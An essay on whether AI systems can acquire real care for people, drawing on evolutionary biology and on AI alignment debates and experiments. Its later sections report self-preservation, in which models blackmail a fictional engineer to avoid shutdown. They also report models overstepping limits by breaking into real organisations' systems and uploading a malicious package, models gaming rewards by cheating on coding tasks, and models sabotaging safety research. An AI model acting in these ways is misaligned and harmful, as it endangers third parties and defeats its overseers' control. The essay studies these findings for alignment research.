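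Language models now imitate sullen teenagers convincingly because they learned to predict human text. This undermines one part of Yudkowsky's argument, the assumption that an AI would resent its makers like a sullen teenager only if programmers wrote that response line by line. A machine can also learn human-like responses from human text, which he didn't consider, with or without the motives behind them.

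In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky distinguishes empathy from sympathy, which people often confuse. He uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by putting your own into a similar state, and "sympathy" for being pleased or hurt by what the other person feels. He guesses that sympathy began between mothers and children or between siblings, and then spread to allies. An animal that winces when its friends wince will avoid hurting them in many kinds of situations without needing a separate instinct for each.

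A computer can predict people in other ways, such as running a separate model of someone without putting itself in that person's state. Yudkowsky imagined an AI whose only goal is to get more paperclips and which treats people as machines with buttons. It might learn to smile at them, but only because smiling gets it more paperclips. He was less pessimistic about other evolved species. He thought a significant fraction of intelligent aliens might have sympathy, because something like it, "having happened once, could happen again".

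### Soares's four objections

Soares developed the argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), in response to the suggestion that a young mind might commonly absorb kindness if the minds around it rewarded kindness and punished its absence. He associated this suggestion partly with shard theorists. One point in its favour is that psychopaths have not taken over the human population, presumably because people can often detect those who don't care about them and refuse to deal with them.

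Soares replies that kindness is only one way to win allies. An agent could also have a long record of honesty, let others inspect how its mind works, or merge completely with a potential ally. Apes can't do the last two, but software might be able to.

He also thinks human kindness has too many adjustable details for a different mind to end up with the same version. People adopt some of a friend's goals but not all of them, lose patience after a certain time, and object to some kinds of cheating more than others. If power corrupts people, something different might corrupt an AI, and its designers wouldn't know to guard against it.

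Another objection is that empathy probably depends on how human brains are built, so an AI could respond differently to the same rewards. The last objection is that a mind may change its values when it examines them. Suppose an AI is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its concern to people it can't see, or it might decide that the concern was a mistake and remove it. Soares compares this to someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it. After enough reflection, the doubt may outweigh the enjoyment, even though it was weaker at first.

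Shard theorists can answer that a mind would protect its concern for others when deciding how to change itself, like the visitor who takes steps to keep caring about a sick friend. But this protection helps only after training has made the concern fairly secure.

### How apes might have learned to wince

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an origin for empathy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, our ancestors lived in groups where it helped to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are too complicated for an ape to work out from scratch, but each ape could use its own brain as a model because it resembled everyone else's. Evolution therefore produced a way of thinking in which an ape pretends to be another ape to predict what that ape will do next.

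People imagine what is happening in each other's heads, and evolution did not completely separate this imagining from their own feelings. When you see someone drop a rock on their toe, you feel some of the pain you imagine them feeling. On this account, friendship, family love and romantic love then blurred together into a more general goodwill. An AI can't take the same shortcut because it doesn't start with a human-like brain. It has no toes or pain signals, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

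Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess and allow that the origin may go back long before primates. It probably does, since rats have cells that respond both to their own pain and to another rat's. The word "accident" is also doubtful. Sympathy that made animals waste effort on rivals would have been a disadvantage, and natural selection had a very long time to remove it. Sympathy may have begun by accident, but it probably lasted because it was useful. Byrnes makes a similar argument about learning within a single lifetime.

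In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution produced real care, and not an imitation, partly because the genome is small. Looking friendly helped our ancestors survive, but a genome can't hold a complete guide to lying, so genes that made people real friends were a simpler way to make them look friendly. Gradient descent adjusts billions of weights directly, so it can store a huge number of separate patterns for seeming friendly. Belrose had treated the small genome as good news.

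Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, doubts such explanations. He points out that people can tell relatives from strangers and the strong from the weak, yet still care a little about all of them, so their kindness to weak strangers can't simply be due to genes having too little room to encode those distinctions. He adds that AI training also takes imperfect shortcuts, and that he has seen no persuasive argument that evolution's shortcuts would lead to kindness and training's wouldn't. This is a good reason for both sides to be less confident, but it isn't a reason to expect a network's friendliness to be real.

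### Exact relatives and giant insects

Biologists have a simple rule for when natural selection favours helping a relative. W. D. Hamilton published it in 1964:

rb > c

Here c is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 0.5, and for first cousins it is 0.125. Suppose an animal loses one surviving offspring by helping, and its relative gains three. Natural selection favors helping a full sibling, because 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1, but not a first cousin, because 0.125 × 3 is 0.375, which is less than 1.

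An animal that could measure exactly how closely it was related to others would have little use for a vague warmth towards whoever was nearby. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups, and who can instinctively tell whether someone shares 50 percent or 12.5 percent of their ancestry. These aliens might form alliances only with relatives or by explicit agreement.

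Some animals can, to some extent, tell closer relatives from more distant ones. In 1982 Warren Holmes and Paul Sherman reported that female Belding's ground squirrels were less aggressive to full sisters than to half-sisters from the same litter. But a reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size because the chick is in its nest. Humans rely partly on cues such as growing up together, which helps explain why families can love adopted children as much as biological ones. So human warmth towards people who aren't relatives may well be due in part to our ancestors' limited ability to tell who was related to them.

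Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the giant insects of science fiction, which cooperate perfectly with each other and have no empathy for humans. Real ants are fairly similar. The workers in a colony are usually the queen's daughters and mostly don't reproduce, so they pass on their genes mainly by helping her. In 1958 E. O. Wilson and colleagues showed that ants recognise their dead by chemicals such as oleic acid. When the researchers dabbed the acid on a living ant, its nestmates carried the struggling ant to the refuse pile.

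Even rescuing the wounded doesn't require sympathy. Matabele ants, which raid termite nests in Africa, carry injured companions home, where most of them recover. Erik Frank and colleagues reported in 2017 that a chemical signal from the injured ant triggers the rescue. We can't be certain that ants feel nothing for each other, but an automatic response to a smell is enough to explain the rescues. They are good evidence for Soares's claim that something other than kindness can serve the same function.

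### Mothers, marmosets and ravens

The evidence from mammals and birds is more encouraging. Every mammal mother produces milk for her young, and in most bird species both parents look after the chicks. Parental care has also evolved separately many times in fish, frogs and insects. If care for one's own offspring is a likely starting point for wider sympathy, as Yudkowsky suggested, then many kinds of animals have that starting point.

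Most species never develop much concern for others beyond parental love, which is compatible with complete indifference to everyone else's children. Male lions routinely kill other males' cubs so that the mothers will mate again sooner. In a 2014 survey of 260 mammal species, Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard found reports of males killing infants in 119.

Consolation is a better sign of wider sympathy. In 1979 Frans de Waal and Angeline van Roosmalen described chimpanzee bystanders approaching the loser after a fight to embrace or touch it. Orlaith Fraser and Thomas Bugnyar reported similar behaviour in 2010 after watching 152 fights among 13 young ravens. The ravens were more likely to comfort a victim after a severe fight, or when they already had a close relationship with it. Asian elephants touch distressed companions with their trunks, and prairie voles groom a cage mate that has had a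 shock, though meadow voles don't.

The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, and their last common ancestor probably didn't console others. Consolation therefore seems to have evolved at least twice, in quite different brains. But the two cases aren't fully independent, since birds and mammals inherited related hormones and some of the same ancient brain structures. Researchers have also mostly failed to find consolation in macaques, which are much more closely related to humans than ravens are. A bystander may also comfort a victim to relieve its own stress or to avoid being the next target.

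How a species raises its young may affect its generosity more than how closely it is related to humans. In a 2014 study, Judith Burkart and colleagues tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. An animal could move food within reach of the others in its group but got none itself. The best predictor of how often a species did this was how much its members helped to raise infants that weren't their own. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys whose whole groups carry and feed the young, were far more generous than chimpanzees. Azure-winged magpies, which also raise young cooperatively, delivered food to each other in a similar experiment that Lisa Horn and colleagues published in 2016.

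Human mothers also get a lot of help, so shared childcare is a plausible explanation for some human generosity, and it doesn't require a unique accident. But shared childcare doesn't make animals generally kind. Meerkats babysit and feed each other's pups, yet dominant females often kill the pups of subordinates. The ingredients of human kindness seem fairly common among social animals, but concern that extends to strangers is rare. We can't learn much from the species in these studies about minds without bodies or offspring.

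### One percent or ninety-two

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about beings unlike themselves. They think the chance is much lower for an AI that learned from artificial tasks and human text. As part of their reasoning, they argue that belief in a God who made all people equal played an essential role in ending slavery, and that nobody knows whether a society can keep such universal concern for centuries without a universalist religion.

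Quakers began much of the British campaign against slavery, so the claim has some basis. But Christian societies had tolerated slavery for well over a thousand years, and the idea of universal concern evidently arose more than once. The Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for impartial care in the fifth century BC, and early Buddhists taught compassion for all living things. Mozi appealed to the will of Heaven, which fits the view that religion matters. The end of slavery across much of the world may have depended more on accident than the idea of universal concern did.

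Christiano's main objection is to the way the list of accidents supports the conclusion. If human kindness needed every item on the list, each one would make it rarer. If each item only made kindness somewhat more likely, a long list would suggest that there are many ways to become kind. Suppose there are five factors, and each independently has a 40 percent chance of being present in a species. The probability that all five are present is

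0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01

so kindness would be as rare as in the 1 percent guess. If any one factor were enough, the probability would be

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

The same five accidents can therefore make kindness very rare or almost universal. The animal evidence suggests the truth is in between. Ravens and chimpanzees both console others, so more than one kind of brain can produce consolation. But chimpanzees did poorly in the food experiment, which shows that having one ingredient of kindness doesn't guarantee the rest.

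Christiano also points out that humans are the only species known to have reached human-level intelligence, and they turned out at least slightly kind. Observing one kind species is ten times as likely if half of such species are kind as if only 5 percent are. This is moderate evidence that kindness is common among such species, provided that unkind species would be just as likely to ask the question. It is much weaker evidence about AI, which comes from a different process.

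### Simulation with one extra part

Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* (2023) directly answers Soares. Sotala starts with how often people predict each other in ordinary life. Two people picking up a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each has some idea of what the other wants. A shopper similarly knows how other customers and the cashier would react to different behaviour. Sotala hypothesises that caring about someone uses the same simulation, plus a part that makes it rewarding to think of them getting what they want.

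Sotala gives the example of a friend who collects dolls. He has no interest in dolls, but he enjoys imagining how pleased she will be with a new one. If she lost interest in dolls, he would want to know. The desire to satisfy a friend's preferences is better in one respect than Byrnes's sympathy reward, which by itself might lead someone to slip an antidepressant into a friend's drink. Someone with that desire would first consider whether the friend wanted the drug.

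Sotala accepts that evolution shaped the complicated rules for when people feel love, envy or hatred, but he thinks the basic motive to care about others is simple. An AI has to predict what people want in order to follow instructions, so ordinary progress in AI might supply most of what it needs to care about them. Designers could also leave out the rivalry and fear that often suppress this motive in people.

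The hypothesis is weakest in its reliance on an extra part that makes an AI value what it understands about others. Byrnes objected that an advanced AI will also have a clear concept of "not killing everyone", and that one could just as easily propose adding a part that makes it value that. Nobody knows how to build either part so that it works reliably. Psychopaths are also a problem for the hypothesis, because many of them understand other people without caring about them.

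*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* suggests that the extra part might arise without a separate mechanism. If an agent learns to predict which situations are rewarding, and represents its own situation much as it represents someone else's, it may start to assign value to what happens to them, even if its original reward was entirely selfish. But, as with Byrnes's tofu and feta, more training would normally teach the agent to tell the two cases apart. Sotala also warns that, if his hypothesis is right, an AI might learn to fulfil the wishes of one person or group and ignore everyone else's.

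### A billionth of the sunlight

An AI might not need to care much about people to spare them. In a 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that people allocate well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weaker beings want, and that it would be strange to be confident that an AI will care a million times less. Sparing humanity could take a tiny share of an AI's resources. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If an AI could use all of the Sun's light and set aside a millionth of it for people, that would be about 2,000 times the amount that reaches the Earth. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that even a very weak preference could decide the matter when sparing people would take so little.

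Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI's slight preference for caring about humans would interact with its other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might alter them to suit its taste. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. Christiano means a narrower kind of concern, which includes trying to understand what weaker beings want and avoiding anything they would find perverse. Soares doubts that even humans have this. He thinks that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would sooner teach it about friendship than simply give it what it wanted.

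The treatment of farm animals shows another limit, since chickens would be better off if people had no interest in them. Christiano deliberately leaves out the case of an AI with other strong preferences about people. His argument is strongest against the claim that a nearly indifferent AI would destroy humanity for a trivial gain. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, partly because killing people could help an AI win a conflict, and because sparing them would take a larger share of the AI's resources while it has little beyond the Earth.

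### By default and by design

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a second run of evolution, starting from something like a jellyfish, would almost certainly not produce human values again. They add that raising AIs in simulated tribes of hunter-gatherers wouldn't reliably produce them either. This is a strong argument against trying to recreate the conditions in which kindness evolved, but designers don't have to recreate them. Chemists can copy a useful molecule from a plant without repeating the plant's evolution. Similarly, the history of human kindness would matter much less if researchers learned how the mechanism behind it works in people today.

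AI designers can also choose which traits to keep. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare evolution with AI development, and the forum post *The selfish machine* presents the difference between blind and guided selection as the most important one. Its main example is domestication, in which breeders select animals for traits that people want. This can make animals friendlier within a few generations. But breeders started with animals that already had social instincts, so domestication doesn't show that selection can create those instincts.

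According to Fortune (2025), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks AIs should have something like maternal instincts, because he sees a mother and her baby as the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The psychologist Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, similarly recommends studying the parents, grandparents and teachers who raise children. According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts are closely connected to chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms.

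An example from Yudkowsky and Soares helps to answer Thagard. They point out that a robot arm works without the blood and skin a human arm needs, and conclude that an AI could do what a human mind does without being kind. But if a machine can do an arm's work without blood, it might also be able to care about people without hormones. That depends on what the hormones do, and the gene-edited prairie voles bonded without working oxytocin receptors.

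The contingency argument therefore counts heavily against the claim that care is likely by default. It is much weaker evidence that designers can't produce care deliberately, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this is impossible in principle. They expect the problem to become more solvable if researchers have many decades and unlimited chances to try again, but they think developers will have neither. The details they list still make the job harder, because nobody knows which ones designers could safely leave out. A designer who got only some of them right might produce something like a meerkat, which cares for the young of its group but will kill them when it has a reason to.

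## Whether training an AI resembles growing up

Developers might produce kindness in an AI even if evolution would rarely produce it a second time. Premise 4 is that training either resembles childhood or gives developers more control than parents have. But the less training resembles childhood, the weaker the human case is as evidence about AI, even if every difference gives developers more control, so the two claims don't support each other.

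### A child and a language model

| | A child | A current language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | the child's own actions and the rewards that followed | mostly imitation of human text, then reinforcement learning |
| What the reward measures | inborn signals such as pain, warmth and company | people's judgements of an answer, or whether it passes a check |
| Who chooses the experience | parents, other people, chance and the child | the developer, during training |
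| Learning during use | never stops | normally stops, because the weights stay fixed |
| Access to the learner | almost no access to individual connections | developers can read and change every weight |

The biggest difference is where behaviour comes from. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that children imitate people because they want to, and that this desire comes from reward. Someone may try skateboarding after their hero takes it up, but is less likely to copy a skateboarder they despise. A brain also has no simple way to turn an observation into an action, because hearing a word and moving the throat to say it involve different signals. A language model reads and produces words in the same form, and the program outputs whatever word the network predicts, so the model will continue a hero's speech or a villain's without wanting to be like either.

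Byrnes uses invented numbers to illustrate how much of a model's ability comes from imitation. A network with random weights might produce a difficult mathematical proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1 percent, human feedback to 1 percent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. The last two stages together make success 300 times as likely, which is a huge practical improvement. But pretraining made it 10⁴⁷ times as likely, which is about 95 percent of the total improvement when measured in factors of ten. A commenter on one of his later essays objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so older evidence for this picture may be out of date.

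The rewards also differ, because human feedback reflects adults' judgements rather than inborn drives. Adults reward what looks good to them, so a model whose subtle error a tired evaluator misses scores as well as one that was right. One critic of Pope and Belrose imagines a model with information about its evaluators' thumbs-up button. If evaluators always press the button when an answer makes them happy, a model whose goal is to make people happy gets the same reward as one whose goal is to get the button pressed.

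### More control than a parent has

Pope and Belrose think the remaining differences strongly favour developers. Pope describes three ways to control someone: influencing what they perceive, influencing what they learn, and changing their thinking directly. Parents and employers do the first two clumsily and the third hardly at all. An employer can't put electrodes in a worker's brain to make them love the job, but developers routinely change a network's weights. Developers can also choose every training example, set the exact reward for each answer and test the result in millions of situations. If something goes wrong, they can restore the earlier version and try again, which parents can't do because a child remembers the failed attempt.

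Pope and Belrose called AIs "white boxes" for this reason. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares objected that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, because gradient descent improves a network whether or not anyone understands it. Byrnes thinks both sides should drop the phrase. It might take him decades to explain why a model said "apple" and not "banana", while an aircraft's designers could soon explain why it tips left in thin air. But nobody can run gradient descent on a brain, even a mouse's.

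How useful this control is depends on the score, because gradient descent acts on motives only through their effect on it. Pope and Belrose argue that this is enough to remove a secret murder plot, because training would repurpose the plotting circuits for something useful. Byrnes replied that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. Belrose saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire, and Byrnes suspects that brains edit desires more crudely than gradient descent would. So the human example doesn't refute the argument, but the argument covers only motives that waste effort. Dev's fear of the camera makes him return wallets, so scoring him on returned wallets would create no pressure to remove it.

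Soares also accused Pope and Belrose of confusing an AI that knows what people want with one that cares. Pope replied that their claim was about the order in which a network learns things. In his view, human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so an AI would come to act on them well before it could destroy civilisation. Soares expects an AI to care instead about things that coincide with what people want only while its abilities and circumstances resemble those in training.

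Being easy to control is also different from caring. Users can often get a chatbot to break its developer's rules with a cleverly written request, known as a jailbreak. Pope thinks jailbreaks show how controllable models are, since a model typically obeys whoever influenced it last. He says that concluding from jailbreaks that AIs are hard to control is like watching table tennis and concluding that the balls have an inner tendency to reverse direction. This is a fair point about control, but if Anna returned wallets after talking to one friend and kept them after talking to another, we would doubt that she cared about the owners. A developer who wants robust care needs a model that is easy to shape during training but hard to talk out of its values afterwards.

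Byrnes objects more broadly that future AI may not resemble today's models. He expects the most powerful systems to learn continually, as brains do. A person lying in bed can work out something new about string theory without any new information. An AI that learned this way could do the same, so choosing what it sees would give developers less control over what it comes to think. Tests of it would also start going out of date as soon as it learned something new.

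Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models. Developers could let the AI learn for a while during the tests and see what happened. They could also interrupt its reasoning or make it explain itself in words. Belrose adds that learning during use tends to be unstable in ways that damage abilities as well as values, so developers would probably notice. These are advantages over a parent, but they help only if somebody recognises the problem while developers can still correct the AI.

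Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next. This works if every generation has good motives and passes them on. It is less convincing if each generation is safe only while people check its work, because the work eventually becomes too difficult to check. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.

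### Second-hand kindness

Chatbots such as Claude, from the AI company Anthropic, generally seem kind. Byrnes considers this some evidence in favour of current models, and finds it implausible that their kindness is just a pretence. But he attributes it to imitation of people. Because people who write kindly are seldom preparing to betray anyone, he reasons, a network that copies them is seldom preparing to do so either.

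Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 percent of a pretrained model's behaviour is nice and would stay nice, 2 percent is nice only until the model has a chance to be treacherous, and 58 percent is rude or incoherent. Training on human feedback removes the rude and incoherent behaviour because evaluators can see it. They can't see which of the nice behaviour is treacherous, so the ratio of nice to treacherous behaviour stays at 20 to 1, and the resulting model is about 95 percent nice and 5 percent treacherous. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share, and points to reports from heavy users that models trained this way lie and cheat more.

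If he is right about imitation, training a model differs from growing up in an important way. People become kind partly because of their inborn drives, their writing reflects that kindness, and the model copies the writing. The model's good behaviour would then result from people's inborn reward signals, and would be little evidence that simple rewards can produce kindness in a network that was never trained on kind people's writing.

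Such a model might still care about others. To predict what Anna will do with the next wallet, a network has to represent something like her concern for the owner. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires it. For example, if a man in a story is asked to recommend his friend for a job they both want, the network needs some representation of the man's loyalty and ambition to continue the story. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to.

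This would explain some strange mistakes. A Claude model running a small vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In a summary of the theory, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

On this theory, the assistant character might care about people even if the network behind it does not. Marks and colleagues describe possibilities for the network that range from a neutral simulator with no aims of its own to something more like an actor with alien goals, who plays the assistant when that is useful. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps users talking, even though none of the characters has that goal.

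One of their experiments suggests that the assistant's preferences also affect text outside its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that said a coin toss would decide between an easy probability question and a script for poisoning a city's water, and cut the message off before the result. The model continued it with "heads", which meant the probability question, 88 percent of the time and with "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same network before its assistant training typically treated both outcomes as about equally likely. This is evidence of a preference and not just a polite way of replying, but a preference for not writing a poisoning script is not necessarily concern for the people who would drink the water.

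### Ruthless unless someone prevents it

Byrnes makes his most pessimistic argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 dialogue about artificial superintelligence. He points out that an AI can't found a successful company or invent a new science by choosing actions at random, and he thinks that in practice it could find the right ones in only two ways. It could imitate people who know what to do, or it could have a goal and search for actions that will achieve it.

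According to Byrnes, an AI that searches in this way is ruthless by default because nothing in the search rules out harmful methods. One program that was supposed to play Tetris learned to pause the game forever to avoid losing. Penalizing such an AI for lying teaches it to avoid getting caught, and rewarding it for making someone happy gives it a reason to drug them.

Byrnes thinks imitation can't produce superintelligence, because it can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without outside help. For the AIs to do the same, they would have to keep changing their own weights and deciding which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that those decisions have to depend on what works. Eventually, the lessons learned in the box would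 outweigh those from human text, and the kindness the AIs had copied would fade.

Humans also plan and learn from reward, and most aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social drives such as sympathy reward and approval reward, which nobody yet knows how to write for an AI. He suggests in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that much of the disagreement over AI is about whether powerful future systems will have something like approval reward, which people have and current language models appear to have.

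The best reply from Byrnes's critics is that an AI could start with human-like motives and keep them as it learned to pursue goals. One commenter on the dialogue thinks it more than 50 percent likely that training for good character, repeated throughout an AI's learning, would be enough to produce nice AIs. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values, and an AI might do the same. It could also check its work against both its principles and the result. Byrnes answers that learning without limit needs some fixed standard of success, and that learning from that standard will eventually replace whatever motives the AI started with.

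This is much like the dispute over whether someone's concern for a sick friend can survive ten unrewarding visits. The AI has an advantage over the visitor because a developer can keep rewarding good character. But the developer has to recognise good character in work that may be too advanced for anyone to follow. The AI also loses this advantage in Byrnes's box, where there is no developer to give the rewards.

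Marks and colleagues give another reason why human-like motives might last. Evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers because modifying an existing structure is easier than starting again. Training may likewise reuse the characters a network already has. They didn't find the theory a worse guide to models' behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded later training, but they accept that this could change. Networks have learned superhuman chess from reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. Another writer notes that heavy reinforcement learning can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which suggests that training does more than make a model more like one person and less like another.

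Soares doubts that even a perfect copy of human patterns of thought would keep an AI human. He imagines an AI that has learned to think exactly like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might apply von Neumann's intelligence to its own situation, notice that it isn't human, and ask what it really wants before deciding whether to help the strange creatures who made it. The answer depends on whether training copied von Neumann's motives along with his style of reasoning.

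### Bad code and bad characters

Experiments on real models show that training on one narrow task can change behaviour in many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained finished language models a little further (fine-tuning) on a small set of examples of code with security holes. The models then became hostile in conversations that had nothing to do with code, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Qwen family. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

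Marks and colleagues explain this by arguing that a malicious person would be more likely than a competent and honest one to write such code unasked, so training on it makes the assistant more like a malicious character. In a similar experiment, training a model to use old-fashioned names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as the country did in the nineteenth century. Researchers at OpenAI also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that increased with the hostility. The pattern had previously been active in response to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better.

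Other traits spread too. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to show a certain character in one field and tested them in others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. Flattery and confident invention carried over strongly, and evil less so. Earlier training also affects what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical examples, and the models ended up with different values.

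These results show that a harmful lesson can spread beyond where the developer put it, and they suggest that a good lesson might spread too. Most of them concern behaviour, but the GPT-4o result is closer to motive because it identifies an internal cause of conduct in many situations. Still, a pattern that makes a model act like a nasty character doesn't show that the model wants anyone to suffer. Finding a "kind character" pattern would likewise leave open whether the model cares about anyone.

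### Permission to cheat

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that is closer to Byrnes's concern, because the harmful lesson came from reinforcement learning. They gave a model factual documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage AI safety research.

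When the researchers' training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model showed much less of the other misconduct. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child playing a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches a child to be a bully, although the two children may do almost the same things.

The result fits Pope and Turner's view of credit assignment. Just as rewarding a helpful toddler with a toy may teach the child to want toys, rewarding a model for cheating when the rules forbid it may teach the model that it is the sort of character who breaks rules. This is probably the closest resemblance between the two kinds of training. The result also makes Byrnes's view that reinforcement will wear away good motives seem too simple, because the same reward did less harm when the context changed its meaning.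 The changed instructions limited how far misconduct spread, but they didn't teach the model to dislike cheating. The experiment measured only conduct, so it can't show whether the better-behaved models cared about anyone.

### Teaching good character

Two large experiments from 2026 tested whether good character also spreads. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the one at OpenAI. The researchers listed 15 desirable traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations in 12 fields that called for these traits. They then replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations.

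The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Another version, whose added conversations were all about health, also improved on tests unrelated to health. On one of these, which offers chances to cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1. When the researchers kept the original mix of conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on the tests they checked. The benefit therefore came from what they rewarded and not from the topics alone.

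The trait-trained model's good behaviour was also harder to undo. Instructions to act as a bad medical adviser cut the comparison model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. When the researchers fine-tuned models to give harmful medical advice, a general measure of good behaviour fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and by 0.08 in the trait-trained one. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of this protection, since the other model had had none.

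Part of the improvement may come from the trait-trained model being more cautious. It refused 23.9 percent of requests in these tests, against 13.2 percent for the comparison model, though it also did better on questions both models answered. It is also unclear whether good character is a single trait in language models. Across a range of OpenAI's models, scores on different tests of good behaviour had an average correlation of only about 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

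Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments in reducing such misconduct. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

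The best training material was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced a moral dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations worked as well as the best examples of resisting temptation, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though many of the stories weren't about blackmail.

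This is impressive evidence that good behaviour can carry over to new situations and that models learn more from reasons than from examples, but it is weaker evidence about motives. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Anna would still care about the wallet's owner if someone called her by another name, but the models' good values seem to belong partly to a role.

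The improvements also lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the researchers used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. This doesn't test Byrnes's prediction about training that rewards success achieved by any means, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded. OpenAI's experiment is more relevant because the other 95 percent of the training was ordinary reinforcement learning. It suggests that a small amount of training in good character can make a difference even when most of the training is for other things, at least at that scale. But neither company has solved the problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

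### Fifteen real computers

The most revealing evidence about care comes from an accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret hidden on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

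In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident. In the worst of the four, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It first looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

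Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements more or less at face value, but later tested them. Researchers restarted the model at various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 saw single pieces of the evidence without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

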